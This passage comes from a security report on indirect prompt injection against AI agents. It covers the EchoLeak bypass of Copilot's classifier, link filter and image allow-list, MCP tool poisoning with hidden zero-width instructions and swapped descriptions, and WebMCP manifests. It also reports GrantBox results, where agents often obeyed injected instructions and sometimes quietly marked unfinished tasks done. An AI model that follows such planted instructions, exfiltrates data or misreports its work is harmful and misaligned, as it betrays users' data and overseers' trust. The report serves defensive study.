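- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The email never mentioned AI and read like instructions to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
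- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link.
- The browser could load images on Copilot's page only from an allow-list of domains. A Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch content from other addresses on request, so the data travelled to a trusted Microsoft address and from there to the attacker.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation leads the model to use internal data without the user's consent. His comparison with older software is essentially Hardy's confused deputy.

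INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft completed the patch in May. Microsoft says no customers were affected. The label "zero-click" is fair, though the employee still had to use Copilot for the attack to work.

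Aim's accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore email from outside. If that setting works as described, it should have blocked this route. However, Copilot would then also ignore the quotes from the buyer's suppliers, which all come from outside. Gruss, of Aim, told Fortune (2025) that the lasting remedy is to fundamentally redesign how developers build agents. Aim also sells a product meant to protect agents in the meantime.

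### The description of a tool

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server supplies a list of tools, with a name, a description and the inputs for each. The model reads this list to decide which tool to call, so descriptions written by the server's developer enter the model's input before the agent has called any tool.

In its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Invariant Labs gave the name "tool poisoning" to attacks that plant instructions in tool descriptions. It said Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor were among the companies and products vulnerable to these attacks.

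A person who approves a tool may not see everything the model reads. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes instructions hidden from human reviewers, for example with zero-width characters. These instructions can make the model choose the poisoned tool over a legitimate one, or change the inputs the model provides when it calls a tool. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that attackers can also use the descriptions of a tool's individual inputs. Reviewers therefore have to check those too.

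Even a thorough review covers only the description as it stood at the time. *MCPThreatHive* notes that MCP doesn't tie an approved description to a fixed version, so a server that passed an audit can behave differently later. Invariant Labs tested this with a server whose only visible tool offered a fact of the day. According to PolicyLayer, a security vendor, the server supplied a new description the second time it started, with instructions to forward the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker's number. The agent could do this because the user had also connected a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server. Invariant ran the test in Cursor but said it would work on any client that remembers approvals and doesn't notice changed descriptions. PolicyLayer classes it as research, not an attack on real users.

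The fact-of-the-day server had no access to WhatsApp, so a reviewer who checked only what that server could do would have found nothing alarming. Similarly, a user who checked LayerX's extension would have seen access to a single website. The agent can call tools from every server it connects to, and a description from one server can lead it to call a tool from another.

Comparing each description with the approved version would take little effort and would have caught Invariant's swap. It wouldn't help against a description that was malicious from the start and got past the reviewer, or against a server whose code changed while its description stayed the same.

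### Tools that come with a web page

An MCP server can do harm only after someone connects it. WebMCP, which Google is testing in Chrome, lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser, and no one has to install them because they come with the page. On the supplier's site, the buyer's assistant might call a function to request a quote instead of finding and filling in a form.

Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's developer documentation for Chrome, warns about two ways to hijack an agent through WebMCP. In a "malicious manifest", a website's tool definitions contain hidden instructions, much as in tool poisoning. In "contaminated output", a tool on an otherwise trustworthy site returns third-party text, such as a user's comment. Search Engine Journal expects contaminated output to be the problem that most websites will face, since it doesn't require a malicious website.

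Google asks websites to label their tools. Its companion guide for site owners, updated in September, describes one label for tools that return other people's text, another for tools with serious consequences, such as moving money, and a third for tools that only read (Chrome for Developers, 2026). An agent can use the labels to decide when to be suspicious of a result and when to ask the user for confirmation.

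The labels should help with contaminated output when the site is honest and knows which of its tools return strangers' comments. They offer little protection from a malicious manifest, because the attacker writes the labels too. Google tells agent builders to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly state otherwise, but a hostile site can label any tool as read-only. The guide for site owners recommends keeping each tool description under 500 characters, which is still enough for a malicious instruction, such as one to mail the contracts folder.

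Google also advises agent builders to use Spotlighting on tool output, but doesn't present it as sufficient. Nasr and colleagues broke a defence of this type. Google accepts in its guidance that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. It also recommends limiting the agent to websites relevant to the task, a rule that ordinary software can enforce.

### How often agents misuse real tools

Demonstrations like Comet and EchoLeak show that an attack can work but reveal little about how often. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, measured this with GrantBox, a test environment that uses real MCP servers instead of simulated tools like AgentDojo's. Its ten servers provided 122 tools, including ones for email, local files, the note-taking service Notion and managing cloud computers. The servers ran in a closed container that the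 researchers could reset after an attack.

A language model wrote 100 legitimate requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones. It then gave each malicious request a plausible reason so that it would look natural in the text where the agent found it. The researchers paired every legitimate request with five randomly chosen malicious ones and ran the resulting 500 cases on four models in two modes. In ReAct mode, the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. In Plan-and-Execute mode, it writes a full plan before it starts.

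| Model | Attack success rate, ReAct | Attack success rate, Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Averaged over both modes, the attacks succeeded 84.80% of the time. Planning in advance helped three of the models but not DeepSeek-V3. It probably helped because an instruction that appears mid-task doesn't fit the plan. Even when the models planned ahead, data-theft attacks succeeded 72% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

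The models sometimes asked for confirmation before destroying data or shutting down infrastructure, especially when they had a plan. They were less careful about quiet sabotage, such as marking unfinished tasks as done. This is a problem for an office assistant, because mailing a folder also looks like routine work.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Their data support this only in ReAct mode. With a plan, GPT-5 had the lowest rate and DeepSeek-V3 the highest. Four models are also too few to settle the question.

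The 84.80% figure is for models with no added defences, and the paper reports no utility figures. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and the latest do far better on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests use different attacks and tools, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from better models. GrantBox is better evidence of what happens when a developer connects an unprotected model to powerful tools and relies on its judgement.

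### Old scams with a new victim

A page can mislead an agent without containing any commands for a model. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, a 2026 paper, argues that research on agentic browsers has concentrated on prompt injection and overlooked the tricks that websites already play on people. A browser agent looks at a page, chooses an action and carries it out, and it may be unable to tell a step in its task from a trap someone has put there. The paper therefore describes the agent as a confused deputy.

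The researchers listed 20 attacks, some from the older web and some specific to language models, and built 18 of them. They found that ten older web threats return, often in a stronger form, when untrusted page content can influence an agent. They also reproduced 14 of the attacks on four models from several vendors, so the problem is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

A classifier that looks for instructions to an AI won't flag a fake login page or a misleading button, such as the "Share" button that LayerX renamed, because these contain no such instructions.

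### Bad components and bad text

In some of these attacks, somebody has installed or connected a bad component, such as the extension in BragJack or an MCP server with a poisoned description. Others work through legitimate components. Reddit, Gmail and Copilot's search tool all came from reputable companies and worked as intended, but they still brought a stranger's instructions to a model or gave the agent something to steal.

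A company can inspect a bad component, refuse to install it, or remove it later, but it can't uninstall bad text that arrives in an email or on a web page. It often can't block the source either, because its employees need the same mailbox and websites for their work.

Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. A server can be harmless when the company checks it and then change its description after approval, so a single inspection isn't enough. A malicious WebMCP manifest is a bad component that nobody installed, so a list of approved software wouldn't block it, but a list of approved websites might.

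Some organisations vet a browser agent as they would any extension, by checking its permissions, vendor and known flaws. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks*, argues that vendors can fix bugs but that no patch changes the authority an agent has while it works. He overstates his case when he claims that two rounds of patches in 2026 did not reduce exposure, since Anthropic's January fix closed the website route that Koi had found. But he is right that the agent's authority remains after patching. Even if the buyer's employer banned every extension and vetted every connector, the supplier's hidden instruction would still reach her assistant, because she asked it to read that page.

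## Whether banning or allow-listing extensions reduces the risk

An employer can decide which extensions run in an employee's browser and which servers the employee's assistant connects to. How much this reduces the risk of prompt injection depends on how many bad extensions and servers the rules keep out, and on how much of the risk comes from ordinary text, which the rules don't filter.

### Bans, blocklists, allow-lists and permission rules

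A ban blocks every component of one kind, such as all extensions or all browsers with a built-in agent. A blocklist blocks only the listed items, while an allow-list blocks everything except the listed items. A permission rule blocks any extension whose manifest requests a particular permission, whoever published it.

Chrome and Edge support all of these in nearly the same way. Administrators set policies centrally, for example through Windows Group Policy or Google's management console, and staff can't override them. The blocklist and allow-list identify each extension by its fixed identifier. To allow only approved extensions, administrators block every extension by putting an asterisk on the blocklist, then add exceptions to the allow-list. They can also force an extension onto every machine, or keep extensions off particular websites.

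Blocklists do poorly against new threats because somebody has to recognise an item as bad before adding it. *AiFrame*, Kahllon's LayerX report on a family of fake AI assistants, describes one that Chrome's store removed on 6 February 2025. An identical copy appeared on 20 February under a new name and identifier. A blocklist entry for the old extension would not have matched the new one.

Permission rules have a different weakness. Malicious extensions don't request very distinctive permissions. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) compared the requests of malicious and ordinary extensions. The malicious ones requested more named permissions (a median of four, against one), but mostly the same ones. Among ordinary extensions, the most common site request was for access to every website. Malicious ones more often listed many separate Google addresses, perhaps because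 Google reviews extensions that request access to every site more closely. A rule against such access would therefore mostly remove legitimate software. An attack on a chatbot also needs little access. The test extension in *Beware EviLLM* (2026) needed only the clipboard, a content script on ChatGPT's page and a connection to the attacker's server.

Permission rules are more useful for limiting the damage when a legitimate extension is compromised. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) argues that an attacker who compromises an extension through its supply chain can't change the manifest and so stays within the extension's existing permissions. That holds if the attacker corrupts a code library that the extension uses, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's store account can also upload a new manifest. If the new manifest adds permissions that carry a warning, Chrome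 normally disables the extension until the user accepts them. But Chrome automatically grants new permissions to extensions that an administrator has force-installed, which are usually the ones the company trusts most.

Keeping extensions off particular websites looks more promising against prompt forcing than either a ban list or an allow-list. An extension that can't run on claude.ai can't send messages from that page, and one that can't run on ChatGPT's page can't type into its input box. A company that blocked all extensions on those sites should have been safe from LayerX's demonstrations there, even without knowing which extension would carry them out. The block also disables legitimate writing aids and prompt managers on the same pages, unless the administrator exempts them.

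### Lists for code editors and MCP servers

Programmers install extensions in their code editors too, and many of those editors now contain an agent. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code lets administrators allow extensions by publisher, name or exact version. Administrators can't base rules on the permissions an extension requests, because extensions request none and run with the same access as the editor. Approving an extension therefore means trusting it with whatever the programmer's account can open.

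Lists for MCP servers are newer and differ between products. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets administrators allow or refuse a server by its name, its web address or the command that starts it. GitHub lets companies give its Copilot assistant a registry of approved servers. Matching on the name alone provides little assurance if the person who sets up the server can choose its name. Matching on the web address establishes who runs the server, but the operator can change its code at any time. For a server that runs on the user's own machine, the start command can specify an exact version of the software. If it doesn't, the machine may fetch the newest version.

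### The case for a ban

The argument for banning a component has four premises:

1. The component gives an attacker a route for injecting instructions.
2. Nobody can yet assess how large the risk is.
3. Removing the component closes the route.
4. The organisation can bear the loss of what the component did.

ClaudeBleed and BragJack show that the route exists for browser extensions. They also support the claim that extensions are hard to assess, because permissions were a poor guide to what those extensions could do. Reviewers can assess an extension by reading its code, but that covers only the current version. Difficulty assessing an extension isn't enough to justify a ban. The possible loss must also be large or hard to undo, as it would be if the contracts folder reached a competitor.

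Removing an extension closes the route it provides, because an extension that isn't installed can't force a prompt. No filter or trained model is as dependable. But the ban must cover the machines people actually work on, and staff sometimes find ways around it.

Some components are easier to give up under a ban than others. Hsu and colleagues found that five of Chrome's ten most used extensions in July 2023 were content blockers. Parker named third-party content embedded in web pages as one source of injected instructions, and content blockers stop some of that content from loading. A total ban on extensions might therefore let in a few injections that a content blocker would have stopped. The case for a ban is much stronger when a component has broad access and staff could do without it.

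### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies, applied this reasoning to entire browsers in *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, by its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts. According to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers 'now'*, they define an AI browser as one that has a sidebar for summarising or searching web content with the developer's AI service, and that can navigate websites and complete tasks by itself, including on sites where the user has logged in. Comet and ChatGPT Atlas were the main examples.

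Indirect prompt injection was only one of the analysts' concerns. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* also lists agents that make expensive mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight, and employees who have the browser complete their security training. Even a perfect defence against injection would not solve those problems, and the analysts thought eliminating every risk was unlikely.

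The best argument for the advice is that wrongly allowing an AI browser can do more lasting harm than wrongly banning one. A company can lift an unnecessary ban in an afternoon, but it can't recall a contract that an agent has sent to a stranger. Thurrott's *Gartner* reports the firm's view that understanding the risks would take years, not months. Staff could still use an ordinary browser in the meantime, and they would have lost little because, according to the same article, no AI browser at the time was much good at automating tasks. The advice was also less absolute than its title. Gartner accepted that a company could assess the AI service behind a browser and approve it if the security was good enough, though companies with little tolerance for risk might need to block for longer.

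Practitioners doubted that companies could do this assessment. In TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*, Will Tran of the security firm Spin.AI said that vendors don't let customers audit a model's internal workings. Akhil Verghese of the consultancy Krazimo said that the terms of service can change and that expecting people to keep up is impractical. Both were criticising Gartner's advice, but if they are right, the case for a temporary ban is stronger, because a buyer who can't assess the risk has less reason to accept it.

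Companies can assess somewhat more now than they could then, because model developers and Gray Swan publish prompt injection scores. However, these scores measure only the model. The BragJack flaws were in the software that connects the model to the browser, so customers could not have learned about them from any model score.

Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* argues that banning AI browsers picks the wrong target, because every risk on Gartner's list comes from the agent and its cloud service and the browser is incidental. Companies already run agents in Microsoft 365, Slack, Zoom and Salesforce, and Microsoft is much harder to ban than Comet. Thurrott notes that even Edge, which comes with Windows, meets Gartner's definition of an AI browser. EchoLeak supports the objection because it took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any AI browser. A ban on Comet and Atlas would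 also not affect the buyer's office assistant, which reads mail and opens web pages.

The objection shows that the ban is incomplete, but an incomplete ban can still help. An injection in a Reddit comment could take Comet to the user's Gmail because a browser agent can use every login in the browser, whereas EchoLeak reached only what Copilot could search. A company that removes the agent with the widest reach reduces what a successful injection can do, even if it keeps three narrower ones. It gains very little, though, if staff then give the same work to another assistant with the same mailbox and web access. Administrators can switch off Edge's AI features and keep the browser, so the problem with the definition matters less in practice. Security Boulevard's article also ends by recommending products for securing agents, just as the extension-security firms recommend theirs.

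Gartner itself seems to expect companies to end up managing extensions more closely. A February 2026 market guide co-written by Mirolyubov and Watts forecasts that 30% of enterprises will use secure enterprise browsers by 2029 to improve how they audit and control extensions (quoted in Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

### How much the stores' own review catches

An allow-list is only as good as the review of the extensions on it, and a company that approves any well-rated extension in Chrome's store is relying on Google's review. Hsu and colleagues gathered records of 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, Google removed an extension 380 days after its last update, and it removed one, TeleApp, 8.5 years after.

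Hsu and colleagues call the 380 days a lower bound, because an extension may have been malicious before its last update. The figure could also be too high for some extensions, because an extension whose behaviour is controlled by a remote server can turn malicious long after its code last changed. Either way, a year in the store does not show that an extension is safe.

Users were no better at spotting the malware. Malicious extensions that had ratings scored a median of 4.997 out of 5, against 5 for ordinary ones. The publisher's record was more informative. Developers with at least one malicious extension had almost five on average, and one developer had 1,041 extensions removed as malware while 434 others were still in the store. Companies would benefit from checking a publisher's other extensions before approving one.

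According to TechSpot, Google replied that some bad extensions do get through, so it also monitors extensions after publication. Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’* adds Google's claim that less than 1% contain malware. This is compatible with the study's findings. The store held about 124,000 extensions in February 2023, so even 0.5% would be about 620 malicious extensions.

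Google could probably have made some of these removals sooner. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) found that 86% of the extensions that broke the store's rules closely resembled ones Google had already vetted. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions with the same background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations, in January, February and March 2023, though none had been updated in that time.

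In the most recent of these studies, *Two Heads are Better Than One*, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) looked for extensions that Chrome had removed for malware but that were still available for Edge. They confirmed malicious behaviour in 13. Eleven of these were still in Edge's store when the study period ended in March 2025, an average of 551 days after Chrome had removed them. One, a screen recorder advertised to privacy-conscious users, copied their Facebook cookies to an outside server every two days. In December 2025 the researchers reported seven extensions that were still malicious, and within a day Microsoft had confirmed and removed five.

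Removal from a store isn't always final either. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that had returned to Chrome's store despite Google labelling them as malware at some point. Google sometimes changed the reason for a removal afterwards, so a few of the 104 may have come back before anyone called them malicious. An Edge administrator could get some protection with little effort by checking each approved extension against Chrome's removals.

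### Approved components that turned on their users

The following four components all got past the kind of check an allow-list relies on. They stole data directly, and none has been reported to have injected a prompt, but an attacker who controls an approved extension on a chatbot's page can usually write to the page as well as read it.

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data, and its customers deliberately install its Chrome extension. On 24 December 2024 an attacker used phishing to gain an employee's access to the Chrome Web Store and published a malicious version of the extension. Ting (2024), the company's chief executive, gives the timeline in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*. The malicious code was active for about 25 hours, and browsers that updated automatically in that time received it. It could steal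 cookies and logged-in sessions, and the attacker was targeting accounts on advertising and AI platforms. An allow-list would have allowed the update because the extension's identifier and publisher were both genuine.

Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) says outside investigators linked the attack to a campaign that may have compromised more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users combined. The list in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* includes several AI assistants.

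Urban VPN is a free extension that had more than 6 million users on Chrome. According to Koi, its own publisher, not a hijacker, released a version on 9 July 2025 that recorded users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI services. The recording ran whether or not the VPN was on, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. The publisher is affiliated with a data broker, and its privacy policy states that it discloses the prompts for marketing analytics.

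Urban VPN had a "Featured" badge, which Google awards after a manual review. Koi concludes that Google's reviewer either missed the recording or didn't object to it. Google may instead have awarded the badge before the July update, in which case the badge was out of date. The extension was still featured when Koi published its findings. A careful company could have discovered the recording, because the privacy policy openly mentioned AI prompts. People who had installed the extension before July never saw the new consent notice.

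**AiFrame.** Kahllon found 30 extensions, with more than 260,000 users, that posed as assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each displayed a web page from the operator's server as its interface. On a command from that page, the extension extracted the text of whatever the user was viewing and sent it back. Fifteen also read email on Gmail's page. Google's current extension rules require developers to include all their code in the package that the store reviews. The AiFrame extensions did so, but their code carried out commands from a page that the operator could change without a store update. Several were also "Featured". In April 2026, SC Media's *‘AiFrame’ browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions* reported six more from the same attackers.

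**postmark-mcp.** This MCP server let an agent send email through a service called Postmark. Its author, not Postmark, published it on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and the first 15 versions worked as described. In September 2025 researchers discovered that the 16th sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the author controlled. If the buyer's assistant had used this server to reply to the supplier, a stranger would also have received her side of the negotiation, without any injected instruction or any mistake by the model. A reviewer who checked only whether the package worked would have approved it, but checking whether Postmark had published it would have led them to reject it.

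### Pinning, delay and repeat review

Three of these four components became harmful through an update, so an obvious defence is to control updates. Pinning keeps a component at one approved version. Delay allows a new version only after it has been public for some time. Repeat review means someone examines each new version before staff receive it, as they did the original.

Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically by default. A company can host its own copy of an extension and decide when to release a new version, but that takes work. After its own incident, Cyberhaven said it planned to give customers more control over when they received new versions. Pinning a version is easier in a code editor that accepts exact versions, or with an MCP server that runs on the user's machine. Customers can't pin the version of a server that somebody else hosts.

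| Component | Would pinning have stopped it? | Would a week's delay? | Would reviewing each update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven | Yes | Yes, since a clean version replaced it within days | Probably |
| Urban VPN | Yes, for users of an older version | No | Probably, since the privacy policy mentioned AI prompts |
| AiFrame | No | No | No, since the operator didn't need an update |
| postmark-mcp | Yes, for users of an older version | Only if somebody noticed in time | Probably |

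The company could have rejected the AiFrame extensions at the first review if it refused any extension that lets a remote page control what the extension reads. Reviewers would need to examine how each extension is built, not just test what it does at the time of review.

Delaying updates protects a company only if someone else finds the problem during the delay. It worked against the malicious Cyberhaven update because Cyberhaven's own security team detected and removed it quickly. Urban VPN's recording ran for months before Koi wrote about it, which is longer than any company would tolerate waiting. If every company waited a week, there would be fewer early users to notice a problem, although researchers and the stores could still inspect the code.

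Pinning versions and delaying updates also hold back security fixes. A company that had pinned Claude's extension in December 2025 would have missed Anthropic's January fix for ShadowPrompt, and any malicious page an employee visited could then have taken control of the agent. Exempting security fixes would leave a gap, because an attacker who has hijacked a publisher's account can describe a malicious update as a fix. This trade-off doesn't arise for many extensions, because their developers have abandoned them. Hsu and colleagues found that 60% of the extensions in Chrome's store had never received an update, and that half of those with a known vulnerability still had it two years after disclosure.

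If a company has the resources to review each new version of an extension, it doesn't have to choose between keeping old flaws and risking new malware. About 36% of the Chrome extensions in Chaudhry and colleagues' data changed version over a study period of nearly three years. A company with someone who can read code should therefore be able to manage a short allow-list, though popular extensions probably change more often than average.

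A company with less time might review an extension again only when its publisher's name changes, in case the extension has been sold, but a name change is a weak sign that an extension is malicious. In the same data, the publisher's name had changed for 20% of malicious extensions and 11% of ordinary ones. Because ordinary extensions are so much more common, a reviewer would have to check roughly a hundred extensions with changed names to find one malicious one, and would miss the 80% of malicious extensions whose publisher's name stayed the same.

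### How much an allow-list could reduce the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that each extension in the buyer's browser has a 1% chance per year of becoming malicious, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n extensions becomes malicious within a year is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is 11.4% for 12 extensions and 3.0% for three.

Suppose also that an injection in ordinary content, such as the supplier's page, has a 5% chance per year of succeeding against her assistant. If this risk is also independent, her chance of avoiding both kinds of compromise for the year is 0.95 × 0.99^n, and her total risk is one minus that. The table also gives the results for a lower and a higher content risk.

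| Chance of injection through content | 12 extensions | 3 extensions | No extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.2% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 29.1% | 22.4% | 20.0% |

With the 5% figure, an allow-list of three extensions removes about half of the total risk. A complete ban removes only another 2.8 percentage points, and no rule about extensions can remove the remaining 5%. A short allow-list removes most of the risk if content is the smaller danger, but even a ban makes only a modest difference if content is a much larger danger than extensions.

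Nobody has measured these inputs well enough to say which row describes a real office. The 1% does not come from the store studies, which count malicious extensions of every kind, including wallpaper extensions that no company would approve. The totals also give every compromise equal weight, although a malicious extension that can't run on the assistant's page or in the buyer's mailbox does less harm than an injection that empties the contracts folder.

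### When extensions don't fail independently

Independence means that one extension turning bad doesn't change the chance that the others will. Urban VPN's publisher put the same recording code in four products across Chrome's and Edge's stores, including an ad blocker and a "browser guard". If the buyer's three extensions all came from one such publisher and always turned bad together, her chance of having any bad extension would be 1% instead of 3.0%, but if it happened she would have three at once. Extensions from unrelated publishers can also turn bad together, as in the Cyberhaven campaign, when one attacker phished many publishers in the same month.

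A shared allow-list also means that one compromised extension can affect many employees at once. Suppose the buyer's firm has 200 employees who each use three extensions. If they all choose different ones, the firm has 600 extensions that could be compromised, and it is almost certain (99.8%) that at least one will be during the year, but each compromise affects only one person. If everyone uses the same three approved extensions, the chance of any compromise falls to 3.0%, but each one affects all 200 employees. The expected number of affected employees is about six a year in both cases.

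Whether a shared list of allowed extensions is better depends on what the firm wants to protect. If every employee's assistant can open a contracts folder, a hijacked assistant on any one machine could leak it, so a shared list protects the folder much better. For the 200 private mailboxes, a shared list replaces regular losses of single mailboxes with a small chance of losing all of them in one day.

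The same calculation gives a worse result for injection through content. If each of the 200 assistants independently has a 5% chance of falling for an injection during the year, at least one will almost certainly do so, whatever the firm decides about extensions. In practice, the assistants probably run on the same model and read some of the same suppliers' pages, so they would tend to fail together, and the firm's chance of a year with no failures is higher than independence implies. But one failure would be enough to leak the folder if every assistant can open it and send mail to strangers.

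## What restrictions cost in lost work

If the buyer's employer bans her extensions or AI tools, she loses the functions they gave her. If it reviews each tool first, she has to wait, and an administrator has to spend time reviewing it. She may also get tired of the rules and do the work with a tool that the company doesn't manage. These drawbacks affect different people, so a company that counts only its administrators' hours will underestimate them.

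### Why staff ignore some security rules

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits they expected compliance to have for themselves and for the company. They would comply only up to a limit, the researchers concluded, so a company should manage compliance like a financial budget. If the researchers are right, banning a popular writing aid may also make staff less careful about other rules, such as those on phishing.

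Seventeen interviews can't show how common these reasons are, but larger studies found similar ones. *Comply or die is dead* examined why 126 employees broke their organisations' rules, and staff described security as conflicting with productive work. Researchers at University College London interviewed about 100 employees in each of two large organisations. According to REF, the UK's assessment of university research, they found that employees without workable support devised their own compromises between security and productivity, which the researchers called "shadow security".

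Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often acting rationally. Advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than Δp × H, where Δp is how much it lowers the yearly chance of harm and H is the size of the harm. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Even advice that stopped the attack completely should then take each user no more than about a second a day. Herley estimated that phishing cost the average American internet user 33 cents a year in direct losses. Valuing time at the minimum wage, advice against phishing would have to take less than 2.6 minutes a year to be worth following.

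Herley was writing about private individuals, whose banks usually refunded their losses. At work, the employee makes the effort, while the company pays for the employee's time and bears most of the loss from an attack. A rule can therefore be worthwhile for the company even though each employee has good reason to ignore it. This is a reason to have software enforce such a rule, provided the rule passes Herley's test for the company as a whole.

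### What staff lose with the tool

Direct measurements of what staff lose when a company restricts extensions are hard to find. Evidence about what extensions do for people suggests that the loss varies a great deal. *Imagining, Studying and Realising A Less Harmful App Ecosystem* (2022) mentions extensions that make text easier for dyslexic people to read. Removing an extension can also speed up a browser. *Impact of Extensions on Browser Performance* (2024) tested 17 extensions that require a login, without logging in. Even unused, seven of them significantly slowed page loading, by an average of 33%.

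Researchers have measured the benefit of AI tools more directly, but mostly for programmers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites two experiments with opposite results. In one, AI made programmers 55.8% faster at a well-defined task. In a later randomised trial, experienced developers working on mature code took 19% longer with AI. Both experiments used older tools than a company would ban now, and neither provides much evidence about tasks such as comparing suppliers' quotes. A company could get a better estimate by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of one department for a month.

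A few people can also lose much more than the average. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*. Generative AI made them more productive and less dependent on sighted colleagues, though they were also more vulnerable than those colleagues to the tools' false statements. Some employers' policies prevented them from using it. For such employees, a ban may remove a way of working independently. Exempting a handful of people adds much less risk than allowing the tool for everyone.

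### Waiting and administrators' time

Staff usually lose much less time waiting for a review than they would under a ban. If a tool saves its user ten minutes a week, the user loses 20 minutes in total to a two-week review, but ten minutes every week under a ban. However, an approval two weeks later doesn't help an employee who needs the tool by Friday. Canale and Soulis write that business units need tools faster than the IT department can provide them, and name this as a main cause of shadow IT, meaning technology that staff use without the department's approval.

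The time administrators spend depends mostly on the length of the allow-list. If a company approves 50 extensions, each has a new version every month, and each review takes an hour, reviews take 600 hours a year, whether the company has 200 employees or 20,000. That is three hours per employee in the smaller company and under two minutes in the larger one. A small company therefore has time to maintain only a much shorter list, so its staff will lose more functions. These numbers are invented, and a company's own records of requests and review times would be a better guide.

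### How many people use unapproved AI

Surveys of unapproved AI use at work give very different results:

- The password-manager company 1Password surveyed 5,200 knowledge workers in 2025. Particle's *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds* gives the share who had used unapproved AI tools as 27%.
- Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.
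- BlackFog, a security vendor, surveyed 2,000 British and American employees. In IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), the figure is 49%.
- Cybernews surveyed more than 1,000 American employees and got 59%, as Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports.
- Resume Now, a careers site, surveyed 1,020 workers in May 2026. In HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 76% had used AI tools they had found for themselves.

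The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. A tool that an employee found for themselves isn't necessarily one the employer has banned, and 41% of Resume Now's respondents said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. Fortune (2025) reported an MIT study in which staff at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The 90% is a share of companies, so only a minority of staff at each one may have used such tools.

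A 2025 study of 48,000 people, which Canale and Soulis cite, comes closer to measuring evasion. It found that 44% of employees had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it. These figures don't show how many people evade a ban, because an employee can also break a policy by pasting a customer's details into an approved chatbot.

Much of this use also carries little risk of prompt injection. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot without tools discloses only that contract, and only to the chatbot's provider. Unapproved agents are the bigger concern. Canale and Soulis quote a vendor's count that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed, based on nearly 10,000 developers' work environments.

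### Whether evasion defeats a ban

LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, argues that bans on AI browsers fail because staff evade them. In CIO Influence he called telling people not to adopt the browsers "a losing proposition", because "productivity always wins", and compared it with earlier attempts to keep personal devices out of the office. Security Boulevard also predicted that staff would evade bans of the kind Gartner advises. LayerX has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells software for controlling AI browsers and a company that successfully banned them wouldn't need it.

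Some support comes from a source with less commercial interest. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model of staff who bring their own AI tools to work, in which banning the tools barely changed the risk. That result depends on the chosen parameter values and wasn't observed in real companies.

A rule can reduce risk even if some people disobey it. If a fraction e of the use continues after a ban and becomes r times as risky as before, the remaining risk is e × r times the original. If 44% of the use continued and was no riskier than before, the ban would remove 56% of the risk. It would increase the total risk only if the remaining use became more than about 2.3 times as risky (1 ÷ 0.44).

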